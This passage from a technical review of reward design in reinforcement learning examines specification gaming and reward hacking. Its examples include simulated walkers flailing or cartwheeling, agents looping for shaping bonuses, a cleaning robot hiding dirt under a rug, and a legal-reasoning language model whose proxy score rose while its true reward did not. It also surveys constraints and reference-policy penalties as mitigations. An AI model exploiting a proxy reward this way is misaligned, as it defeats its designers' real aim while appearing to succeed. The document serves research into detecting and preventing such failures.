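These theorems all establish that bad policies with high proxy returns exist, but training may never reach them. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition of hackability also includes conflicts between the proxy and the true reward that hardly matter. A dishwashing robot's reward would count as hackable because the robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no training run on dishes will find that policy. The definition also includes tiny reversals in how the two rewards rank policies. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

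The experiments likewise contradict the view in its strongest form. The true reward did not fall in four of the nine cases that Pan and colleagues built to be faulty. In the small environments of Karwowski and colleagues, where the program could get very close to the optimum, the true reward did not rise and then fall in about 80 per cent of experiments. Those agents did not necessarily perform well, since a true reward that never falls may never have been high. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of language models trained on legal reasoning, for example, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

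Whether this view holds depends largely on what "hard enough" means. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for an idealised agent, that a sufficiently capable agent will do worse than the status quo unless the designer supplies an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that a suitably limited agent can do better than the status quo with any amount of information, however small. Nobody knows where a simulated walker falls between these two cases.

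At least one experiment suggests that training in simulated bodies can optimise an imperfect reward hard enough to make it fail. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment with Half-Cheetah, a standard two-legged running body, in which better optimisation produced a cartwheel. It beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Years of weaker training on the same benchmark had not produced the cartwheel.

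Researchers can therefore test the view on any odd gait. If the view is right, the gait should score higher on the proxy than the sensible one and appear more often as the learner gets stronger. The cartwheel passes this test, but some of the strange humanoids that Heess and colleagues trained do not. They scored lower than better-looking humanoids trained on the same reward, so harder optimisation should have removed their gaits.

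## Is the odd behaviour optimal under the reward, or a failure of learning?

Heess and colleagues' lower-scoring humanoids had failed to learn, whereas the Half-Cheetah cartwheel was a success as measured by the reward, the only measure used in training. Both can look equally absurd on video, so watching a trained policy is a poor way to judge a reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this method cannot distinguish a reward that fails to reflect what people want from a training run that failed to optimise the reward.

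The four explanations of artifacts make different predictions about returns. If a shaping reward has moved the optimum, or a strong optimiser has exploited an imperfect proxy, the odd behaviour should get a higher return than the behaviour the designer wanted. If the reward doesn't specify enough about how to do the task, the two returns should be about the same. The argument for varied environments predicts that the returns will be nearly equal on flat ground, but that the odd behaviour will do clearly worse on rough ground. If the odd behaviour gets a clearly lower return than acceptable behaviour in the environment where the agent trained, none of these explanations applies, and the problem is a failure of learning.

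### Comparing two returns

A designer can find out which has happened by running the odd policy and an acceptable one many times in the training environment and comparing their average returns under the training reward. The acceptable policy might come from another random seed, a hand-built controller or a training run with a style reward.

| Return of the odd behaviour | Meaning | What to change |
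|---|---|---|
| Higher | The reward favours the odd behaviour | The reward, or the set of policies the agent may use |
| About the same | The reward does not distinguish the two | Add something that does, such as a style reward, example data or harder ground |
| Lower | Training missed a better policy | The learning: starting states, exploration, number of runs, potential-based shaping |

The invented walker can give all three results. Under its original reward, flailing returns 235 and upright walking 230, so a better optimiser would only flail more reliably. Under a reward for moving at exactly 1.50, the two gaits return the same. Now suppose that a run under the original reward ends in a stumble worth 180. The reward already ranks upright walking 50 higher, so the designer should work on the learning. (This may still end in disappointment, because a learner good enough to escape the stumble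 may go straight past the upright gait to flailing.)

If any acceptable policy has a higher return than the odd one, the odd one is not optimal. A lower return for the acceptable policy is less conclusive, because another acceptable policy that nobody has trained might still have a higher return than both, as may be the case for the vibrating robot dog. The comparison must use the same return as training, including discounting, every shaping term and the rules for ending an episode, because a task score or a sum of raw rewards can rank the two policies in the opposite order.

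### Equal returns for scooting and walking

Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, come close to running this test. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with a reward that depended only on the speed of its torso, and it learned to scoot with the top of its torso dragging on the ground. They then kept the reward the same and added recorded experience from a model predictive controller, a program that uses a model of the body's physics to plan a fraction of a second ahead. When a quarter of the stored experience came from the controller, all five runs with each of two learning algorithms ended in an upright walk. Several settings, with and without the controller's data, reached similar returns.

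A four-legged robot gave the same result. It learned to vibrate its legs under ordinary training and to trot when trained with the controller's data, and the two behaviours again earned similar returns. When Xing and colleagues replaced the trotting data with bounding data and changed nothing else, the robot learned to bound.

The paper describes the odd gaits as "locally optimal" in one place and "technically optimal" in another. These claims differ, because a local optimum has something better elsewhere. Similar returns fit neither claim especially well and suggest a tie instead. "Similar" does allow for a small gap, and a gap of only 2 per cent is enough to make the invented walker flail. But on some seeds the four-legged robot's trot drifted during longer training while its reward stayed high, as one would expect if the reward did nothing to keep the gait from changing.

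The same method also exposed a failure of learning. The team rewarded the four-legged robot for following a barrel roll and for completing it. The robot completed the roll only when it was trained with the controller's data. A completed roll should earn more under that reward, so ordinary training had probably settled on a behaviour that earned less than the robot could have achieved.

Xing and colleagues suggest that this happens through the replay buffer, a store of past experience. Their algorithms improve the policy at states drawn from the buffer. If the walker falls early in training, the buffer fills with states near the ground, and the policy improves mostly there. The walker then scoots better, which fills the buffer with more scooting. After 200,000 steps, the ordinary walker's torso was about 0.20 metres above the ground, compared with 1.23 metres for the walker trained with the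 controller's data. The controller's data adds upright states to the buffer, and the program learns its own best actions in those states rather than copying the controller's.

This mechanism can determine which of several equally good gaits a robot learns, and it can also trap a robot in a worse one. More data from the controller did not help further. When half or three quarters of the buffer came from the controller, the walker still earned a high return but jumped about and fell, probably because the buffer contained too many states it could not reach by itself.

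### Three valid rewards, three different results

Potential-based shaping gives a cleaner way to study learning, because it leaves the best policies unchanged. If two rewards that differ only in this shaping lead to different behaviour, the difference must come from training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this to compare several rewards on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds.

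In both tasks, the agent starts in one corner of a grid and must reach the opposite corner. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening blocks the way. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with no task reward. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. It learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of task, view and reward, and registered their measures and statistical tests before each experiment.

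Two of the rewards used a valid potential based on distance to the goal, one measured in a straight line and the other along the shortest path through the opening. For comparison, another reward gave a bonus for each reduction in straight-line distance and no penalty for moving away, as in the bicycle experiment. The table gives the results on LavaCrossing. Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps.

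| Reward | Average success during training, 7×7 view | Same, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Same, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 56% | 44% | 23% | 19% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 79% | 29% | 43% |
| Bonus for progress only | 0% | – | 8% | – |

None of the 20 agents with the progress-only bonus learned either task, although agents with the larger view and no bonus solved SimpleCrossing every time by the end of training. The bonus agents went round in loops and collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses before the time limit of 324 steps. If those bonuses arrived evenly, they were worth about 3.3 after discounting. Going straight to the goal is worth less than 2, with at most 1 from bonuses and less than 1 from task reward. By the return test, looping was better under this reward, and the agents had learned well. Their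 loops were also worth more than the one Khabibullaev and Dandekar analysed, a shuffle between two neighbouring cells worth about 2.0. The bonus agents had the fewest early deaths, presumably because an agent that loops near the start rarely meets the lava.

The first three rewards in the table have the same best policies, apart from a small effect of the time limit, but average success with the larger view ranged from 45 to 84 per cent. The unshaped agents' main difficulty was finding the opening. In a separate analysis of five of them, 88 per cent of the episodes that ran out of time ended on the near side of the lava. The shortest-path potential, which leads through the opening, beat the unshaped reward with both views, though the difference was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499, compared with p = 0.007 for the smaller). The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit,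 since it often leads to a part of the barrier with no opening.

It also more than doubled early deaths, because the theorem requires the potential to count as 0 wherever an episode ends, including in the lava. Both potentials are −1 at the start and rise to 0 at the goal. Halfway to the goal in a straight line, the potential is −0.5, so a step into lava immediately gives a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12.

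The agent gains nothing over the whole episode by entering the lava. It collects the same discounted total of 1 in shaping reward whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal, and dying forfeits the task reward. Entering the lava only gives the agent immediately the shaping reward it would otherwise have collected in small amounts on the way. An agent that could estimate future rewards accurately would ignore this difference in timing, but early in training its estimates are poor. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of cells next to lava, as a designer might do to keep the agent away. This did not speed up learning, and 56 per cent of early episodes still ended in lava. Lowering the potential beside the lava increases the reward for the last step into it.

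Valid shaping could also stop an agent from learning the task. On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 agents with the shortest-path potential looped until time ran out and never learned the task, while all 10 unshaped agents learned it. Because the potential is negative, an agent that stands still receives a small positive reward at every step, up to about 0.01 at the starting distance. In the failed runs, looping episodes collected a total reward of 2.51 to 2.77, while episodes that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14.

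But those sums are undiscounted. With discounting, looping earns at most 1, and reaching the goal in 20 steps earns about 1.78. Seven other agents with the same reward learned to reach the goal in 94 to 100 per cent of episodes, so this agent could have learned a good policy too. Its loops were therefore a failure of learning, even though they look just like the loops of the agents with the progress-only bonus.

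Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small rewards for standing still caused the failures, so they ran ten more agents with every non-terminal potential raised by 1, which turns those rewards into penalties. Two of the ten still never learned, so the rewards cannot be the whole explanation. An agent with a small view may be unable to predict returns that depend on its position in the whole grid, or the program's automatic rescaling of rewards may interfere with learning, but neither possibility has been tested. Ten runs per condition on one small grid are not enough to show how common such failures are.

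### Potential-based rewards on a running humanoid

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, made a similar comparison on a simulated MIT Humanoid robot with ten powered leg joints and its arms held still. The baseline reward function rewarded following commanded speeds and penalised effort, jerky commands and falling. They added three common shaping terms to it, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. One version added these terms directly to the reward at every step, and the other used them as potentials, rewarding only changes in them. They ran each of the three set-ups ten times and scored all the policies on the baseline reward alone.

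The potentials hardly sped up learning. Agents trained with them reached a slightly higher baseline return slightly sooner than those in the other set-ups, and their results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the baseline.

The two kinds of shaping differed more when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Potential-based shaping gave much the same result at every weight. With direct shaping, large weights made the robot satisfy the shaping term but do worse on the baseline reward. The term for an upright torso reduced performance the most, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, direct shaping kept the body height at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the robot trained with potentials ran at 0.639 metres.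 Potential-based shaping is therefore less risky when a designer is unsure of a weight.

The return test can also be applied to an artifact from this experiment. With only the baseline reward, the robots tended to run with their legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues think this stance made the body steadier from side to side and so helped the robots avoid falling early in training. The stance persisted, and these robots often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping straightened the legs. Measured by the baseline reward, robots trained with potentials scored slightly higher than the inward-legged ones, which suggests that learning without shaping got stuck. Robots trained with direct shaping scored slightly lower, which suggests that the inward stance earned slightly more reward. Because both gaps are small, the most plausible reading is that the two stances earn nearly the same reward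 and that early training determined which one the robots adopted.

There is a complication. Discounting inside the shaping reward made training unstable, so Jeon and colleagues left it out and paid Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This breaks the guarantee, as they acknowledge, but only slightly:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\,0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\,\big] + 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

The bracket is valid shaping for a learner with a discount factor of 0.99. The remainder is direct shaping at one hundredth of the weight. It comes to at most 0.06 per step, compared with up to 15 for following the commands, so it is far too small to override the task. It could still determine which of two gaits is optimal if their rewards were otherwise equal, so the straight legs may not be purely an effect of easier learning.

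### Rewards tuned to one learner

Designers usually adjust a reward until their own learning program gives a good result, which makes it hard to tell a fault in the reward from a failure of learning. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) investigated how well such rewards work with other learning programs. In their grid world, food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

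Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed free of hunger. They then repeated the ranking with a different discount factor or learning rate. The correlation between rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), so a reward that did well in one set-up was hardly more likely than any other to do well in the next.

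They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts, all of which made the intended policy optimal at least in the easier layouts. One of these rewards gave agents about 232,000 steps without hunger over the course of training with one algorithm, and 107 steps with another. In the easier layouts, at least, this was a failure of learning, because a reward's best policy does not depend on the algorithm that looks for it. (It does depend on the discount factor, so some of the changes in the first experiment may reflect a change in the optimum.)

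In a second study, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much better than the one they submitted. Almost all of the 30 participants (97 per cent) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward.

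More seriously, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts, usually because they judged each situation by itself, while the agent adds up rewards over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink for ever, even though the ranking of situations looks sensible.

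A rough calculation shows why a hungry agent can do better by drinking than by going to distant food. Drinking earns it 0.3 at every step. If the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller grid, the agent has a 61 per cent chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives, in which case it cannot eat. If it does not become thirsty on the way, it earns 0.3 for each of the nine steps there, 1 for each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 for each of nine thirsty steps back. That averages 0.13 per step, less than half of what it earns by drinking. Only 30 per cent of the participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

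An expert who inspects a reward one step at a time can therefore miss that the odd behaviour is optimal. Experts who keep adjusting the reward may be compensating for a weak learner by adding terms that change the optimum for every other learner.

### Checks that need little or no training

Some faults show up before a full training run. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes an agent that received 0.02 for every step forward and walked in circles, succeeding about 5 per cent of the time. The study's automatic check warns of this pattern if, in a short trial run, the average return is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20 per cent. But it doesn't compare the return with what a successful episode would earn, so it can also flag an agent that is merely slow to learn. On one puzzle, average success was 71 per cent with the check on and 100 per cent with it off, though each setting had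 only three runs.

A fuller check scores recorded behaviour and needs no training. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had an expert watch pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing task, and choose the better landing in each. Their coefficient measures how often the reward gives the higher return to the clip the expert chose, from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Eleven practitioners, in groups of six and five, then tuned the task's eight reward weights. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time when the practitioners had seen the coefficient, and 20 per cent when they had seen only the returns (p = 0.042).

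This amounts to repeating the return test over many pairs. If the reward agrees with the expert on pairs that include the odd behaviour, and training still produces that behaviour, the learning is at fault. But the coefficient records only which return is higher, so it doesn't distinguish a near-tie from a strong preference.

Neither check predicts how common a behaviour will be partway through training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bad behaviour can spread without earning more than the good one. The researchers trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer, using a learned reward that scored success from camera images. Correct openings rose by 10.2 percentage points, and openings of the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When they instead based the reward on the simulator's own record of task completion, correct openings rose by 13.9 points and wrong ones by only 1.6,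 which was within the margin of error.

This happens because most of the untrained arm's attempts opened nothing and scored far below both. When training penalises departures from the initial policy, the optimal policy gives each attempt a probability proportional to its initial probability times exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 10 per cent of a walker's early attempts are upright walking with a reward of 1, 10 per cent are flailing with a reward of 0.9, and 80 per cent are falls with a reward of 0. Flailing rises to 19 per cent of attempts at β = 1 and to 27 per cent at β = 0.1. Upright walking replaces it only under much stronger optimisation, with flailing dropping below 1 per cent at β = 0.02.

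An odd gait with a lower return may therefore be common because training stopped too soon, even without a local optimum. Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict, before training, which of three block arrangements would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

Researchers could settle the question for a particular artifact by publishing the discounted returns of the odd policy and at least one acceptable policy, under the same full training reward and over several seeds. They could also start another training run from the acceptable policy. If the policy moves steadily towards the odd behaviour, the reward favours that behaviour. If the policy stays where it is, the original run probably got stuck. Of the locomotion studies, Jeon and colleagues' comes closest to supplying these numbers. If the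 robot kept its legs straight in any of their ten baseline runs, comparing that run's return with the others would answer the question for that robot without new training.

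## Do limits on the policy work better than more reward terms?

When an odd gait earns the highest return, a designer can change the reward or restrict the policies the agent may use. Most designers add reward terms. The hackability theorem gives a reason to try restrictions, since a proxy reward that is unsafe over all policies may be safe over a smaller set. A restriction can constrain something measurable, such as joint torque, or limit how far training may move from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably.

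### A constraint as a penalty that sets its own weight

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the limits separate from the reward. In the form used by Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

Each C_k is a cost, such as 1 for every step on which a knee touches the ground. J_{C_k}(π) is its expected discounted total, and d_k is the highest total the designer will accept. A common way to solve the problem is to combine everything in one expression, the Lagrangian:

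$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

The program improves the policy for the current multipliers λ, then adjusts the multipliers. It raises λ_k if the policy exceeds limit k and lowers it if the policy is below the limit, but never below zero. While the multipliers stay fixed, the policy is maximising the reward minus the sum of the costs, each multiplied by its own λ_k. A constraint therefore acts as an ordinary penalty whose weight the program adjusts.

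Suppose the invented walker earns its speed plus 1 for staying up, and its effort may not exceed 0.20 per step. Flailing is faster but uses 0.25, so the program raises the multiplier on effort from zero. At a multiplier of 2, flailing and upright walking earn the same. Just above 2, upright walking earns more, effort falls to the limit and the multiplier stops rising. A designer who sets the weight by hand has to find a value between 2 and 7.5, because the walker flails below that range and stands still above it. If the designer later doubles the reward for speed, the weight needed to prevent flailing doubles to 4. The program finds the new weight itself, and the limit stays at 0.20.

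The designer no longer has to search for a penalty weight, but the final policy also maximises a reward with fixed penalties, weighted by the final multipliers. Ties aside, the designer could have reached the same policy by tuning those weights by hand. The limit also has to be right. If the limit on average effort is 0.22, a walker that flails 40 per cent of the time and otherwise walks upright meets it, and earns 2.54 per step compared with 2.50 for always walking upright. If flailing used less effort than upright walking, any effort limit that ruled out flailing would also rule out upright walking.

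### Why a trust region does not keep a gait natural

PPO, the algorithm behind many of these walkers, keeps each new policy close to the old one. This sounds like a safeguard against strange gaits, but the "old" policy is only the one from the previous update. The related algorithm that Kim and colleagues use makes this explicit by requiring

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_i) \le \delta$$

where π_i is the current policy and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. This allowed region around π_i is called a trust region. It exists because the program estimates advantages from the current policy's experience, and those estimates become unreliable as the policy changes. After each update, the region moves with the policy. It limits the length of each step but not where training ends.

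A penalty for distance from a fixed reference policy, J(π) − β D_KL(π‖π_ref), limits how far training can move the policy. Suppose a walker starts out flailing in 1 attempt out of 100 and walking upright in the rest, flailing scores 0.05 more, and β is 0.1. If the starting policy is the fixed reference, maximising the penalised objective multiplies the odds of flailing by exp(0.05/0.1), or 1.65, so flailing settles at 1.6 per cent. If the penalty instead measures distance from the previous policy, the odds are multiplied by 1.65 at every update, and flailing reaches 60 per cent after 10 updates and 99.6 per cent after 20. PPO clips its updates instead of penalising them, but the policy can drift in the same way, and locomotion training often runs for thousands of updates.

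### Tuning limits instead of weights

Kim and colleagues trained seven simulated robots, six four-legged and one humanoid, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. The reward had only three terms, for following commands, using little torque and acting smoothly. Eleven constraints covered the rest. Some limited how often something happened. For example, parts other than the feet could touch the ground on at most 2.5 per cent of steps. Others limited an average, such as the speed at which a foot slid along the ground. One constraint used the symmetry measure of Yu and colleagues.

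The team found Lagrangian methods unstable and sensitive to their settings, so it used a logarithmic barrier, which adds log(d_k − J_{C_k})/t to the objective for each constraint. This also acts as a penalty with a changing weight, equal to 1/(t × margin), where the margin is the gap between the limit d_k and the current cost J_{C_k}. At the team's setting of t = 100, the weight is 0.1 when the margin is 0.1, and 1 when the margin is 0.01. An untrained robot usually starts outside its limits, so the program temporarily loosens each broken limit to just above the current cost.

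The team retuned only one reward coefficient between robots, the one for torque, but they also changed the limits on body height and foot clearance, and set the humanoid's range of hip angles by watching videos of the real machine. A foot clearance in centimetres is easier to choose than a reward weight, which has no meaning by itself. But with three reward terms and eleven constraints, the design has fourteen things to specify, two more than the reward-only design they used for comparison.

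The researchers tuned a constrained design and a reward-only design on a robot called Raibo, then applied both to ANYmal C, which weighs twice as much. They changed only the torque weight, reducing it in inverse proportion to mass. The constrained version followed commands about as well as on Raibo. The reward-only version followed them poorly and held its hips far from their normal position, because the penalties had different sizes on the heavier body. On Raibo, the reward-only version had followed commands more closely, with an error of 0.36 compared with 0.50. Most of that gap disappeared when the constrained version used the same tracking formula, so the constraints mainly helped with the move to a new robot.

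The team also corrected a simple walker that scraped its body, slid its feet and ignored the intended trot. This took nine rounds of training with penalties and three with constraints. With a penalty weight of 100 on sliding, the feet still slid too much, and with a weight of 10,000 the reward for speed fell from 0.96 to 0.78. This is a good example of why penalties are difficult to tune, but it can't show how large the difficulty is. It is a single tuning history, written by the inventors of one of the two methods, who changed the penalty weights by factors of ten or a hundred.

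Kim, Lee and Park (2024), in *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, got much of the same convenience from an ordinary reward. They gave each quantity an allowed range and added a term that depends on z, the distance inside the edge of the range:

$$B(z; w) = \begin{cases} \log z, & z > w \\ \log w - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(\tfrac{z - 2w}{w}\right)^2 - 1\right], & z \le w \end{cases}$$

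The term changes slowly well inside the range and falls more and more steeply outside it. For body height, which had to stay between 0.52 and 0.66 metres, moving from the middle of the range to its edge lowers the robot's reward by 0.14 per step, and moving the same distance past the edge lowers it by another 0.46. Every such term had a weight of 0.1 throughout training.

The team's robot climbed a 58-centimetre step in all five attempts, and a newer model did the same with a 67-centimetre step. In simulation, robots trained with a standard reward got worse at high steps as training continued, and eventually stood still. But the standard reward lacked the barrier version's instructions about gait, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the terms' shape from the effect of the information in them. The ranges also needed tuning for each task, and an overly strict foot-height term made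 the robot lift its feet too high. Still, this result suggests that part of the benefit of constraints comes from stating acceptable ranges in physical units, which a reward term can do too.

### Constraints on style

*CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations", uses a simpler method. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, compute at each step a probability that all further reward ends:

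$$q = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\, \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Here c_i⁺ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, c_i^max is a running average of the largest recent excess, and p_i^max caps the probability. The simulation doesn't actually stop. Training just multiplies the present reward and everything after it by 1 − q. The effect is severe. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, a robot that exceeds a limit at every step with q = 0.05 has a return of 16 instead of 100. (The method needs rewards that are never negative, or else ending them early could be an advantage.)

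The team trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with two groups of constraints. The safety constraints forbade knee and body collisions, and limited the force of each footfall and each joint's torque, speed and acceleration. The style constraints required a level body, hips near their default angle, a minimum time in the air for each foot and no more than two feet on the ground while moving. When the team gave every constraint the maximum probability of 1, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit. They kept that setting only for collisions and heavy footfalls, and raised the others from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

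When the style constraints applied only on flat ground, the robot succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts on a real course with stairs, a slope and a platform. It succeeded in 34 per cent when they applied everywhere, because a robot that must keep its body level can hardly climb a platform. Li and colleagues had the same problem with a reward penalty for a tilted torso, which they had to switch off on uneven ground. Rules about how a robot moves seem to need exceptions whether they are written as constraints or as reward terms.

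Chane-Sane and colleagues compared their method with other ways of enforcing constraints, and it did well. On flat ground, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time with their method, compared with 8 per cent with an established one. They did not compare their method with a tuned set of reward penalties.

### Constraints for the hardware and energy for the gait

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison. It also divided the task differently between constraints and reward. The constraints, enforced as in *CaT*, covered only what the machine can tolerate: torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, abrupt commands and body tilt. The reward had a term for following commands and a penalty for mechanical power, and the penalty increased during training. Neither the reward nor the constraints specified a gait. The robot, a four-legged Unitree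 Go2, also received a height map of the ground.

The table shows the main versions. A higher terrain level means harder ground. The last column gives the share of steps that exceeded a limit, for the limit and joint with the highest share. Each row averages 12 training runs, except the penalty version, which averages three.

| Version | Terrain level | Cost of transport | Steps over limit |
|---|---|---|---|
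| Limits as constraints, energy term | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| Limits as penalties, energy term | 3.01 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| No limits, energy term | 2.50 | 1.53 | 53.4% |
| Limits as constraints, no energy term | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| Limits and gait rules as constraints, energy term | 2.65 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| Conventional reward with many terms | 3.00 | 0.64 | 13.3% |

The first two rows compare constraints with penalties most directly, and constraints did better on every measure. The penalty version exceeded its torque limit about 15 times as often as the constrained version. But the penalties were at a disadvantage because they all shared one weight, although the quantities have very different units. The team tried three values for that weight. Under the published formula, exceeding the acceleration limit by a tenth (an excess of 80) is penalised 8,000 times as heavily per step as exceeding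 the tilt limit by a tenth (an excess of 0.01). *CaT* avoids this problem by dividing each excess by its recent maximum. A designer setting penalties by hand would at least have divided each excess by its limit.

 

Compared with the conventional reward, the penalty version also achieved about nine tenths of the fall in violations and five sixths of the fall in energy use. Separating the hardware limits from the gait, and dropping the gait terms, probably mattered more than how the program enforced the limits. The fractions are rough because the conventional version differed in other ways too.

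Limits alone did not produce a good gait. Without the energy reward term, the robot stayed within its limits almost all the time but bounded, with all four feet off the ground for about a quarter of the time. Adding the energy term changed the gait to a trot and cut the cost of transport by 76 per cent. Yu and colleagues had relied on low effort for the same purpose. Adding constraints on air time and foot contacts made the robot keep bounding even with the energy term.

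The bounding robot reached harder terrain than the trotting robot in simulation, but on the real machine it failed all five attempts at a course of two platforms and a ramp, while the trotting robot succeeded in four. In simulation, a 20-millisecond delay that was absent from both robots' training nearly tripled the bounding robot's tracking error and raised the trotting robot's by about a third. The trotting robot was also limited, because it trotted at every speed and never switched to a walk.

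### A gap that can be measured exactly

In most tasks, nobody can say how far the proxy is from the true reward. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small task in which the gap is known. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. The proxy counts the patches that a sensor no longer detects, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. The cost is 1 for each patch covered, plus 1 if the robot is still carrying dirt when time runs out. Over any episode,

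$$\text{proxy} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}$$

A covered patch adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost, as does dirt that the robot picks up but never delivers. A delivered patch adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward. The robot can carry only one load at a time, so nothing counts twice.

The robot covered two patches and delivered none when it was trained on the proxy alone. Adding the cost to training led it to deliver two of the four patches without covering any. The remaining cost of 1 must come from dirt the robot was still carrying at the end, although Osei describes the final policy as free of such behaviour.

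This is weaker evidence for constraints than it appears. The multiplier stayed at 2, so the "constraint" was a penalty with a hand-set weight. The penalised robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and only it learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. With a multiplier of 1, the proxy minus the cost equals the true reward, so a designer who can write down this cost can already write down the true reward.

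Osei derives a firmer guarantee from a hard cap on the cost but does not test it. If the cost can never exceed K, the true reward is at least the proxy minus K in every episode. With K = 0, the robot cannot cheat, but it could still meet the cap by doing nothing.

### Staying where the proxy can be trusted

With a reference policy, the designer doesn't have to foresee each exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy (their "base policy") encounters. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. Human drivers almost never park on a slip road indefinitely, so this correlation gives no information about what happens when cars do.

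Their main theorem turns this into a bound. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and let μ_π be the discounted visit counts of policy π, scaled to add up to 1. Let Δ_true be the amount by which π beats the reference policy on average true reward per step, and Δ_proxy the amount by which it does so on the proxy, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

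$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \Vert \mu_{\text{ref}})}}{r}$$

The left side is the true improvement, which nobody can observe. The right side is the improvement in the proxy minus a penalty for visiting different situations, measured by the chi-squared divergence χ². If r is 0.8, the proxy improves by 0.4 standard deviations and χ² is 0.25, the true reward must improve by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If χ² is 1 instead, the right side is negative and no longer guarantees any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a multiple of the square root of χ².

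The penalty applies to the situations visited because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step takes almost the same actions, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities cannot give a comparable guarantee.

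Chi-squared (χ²) also penalises a new policy much more than the KL divergence does for visiting states that the reference policy rarely visits. If the new policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a state where the reference spends 0.1 per cent, χ² is about 9.8 and the KL divergence is about 0.37. If the reference spends only 0.001 per cent of its time there, χ² rises about a hundredfold, while the KL divergence only a little more than doubles.

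The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with chi-squared penalties in both middle columns. Less negative is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
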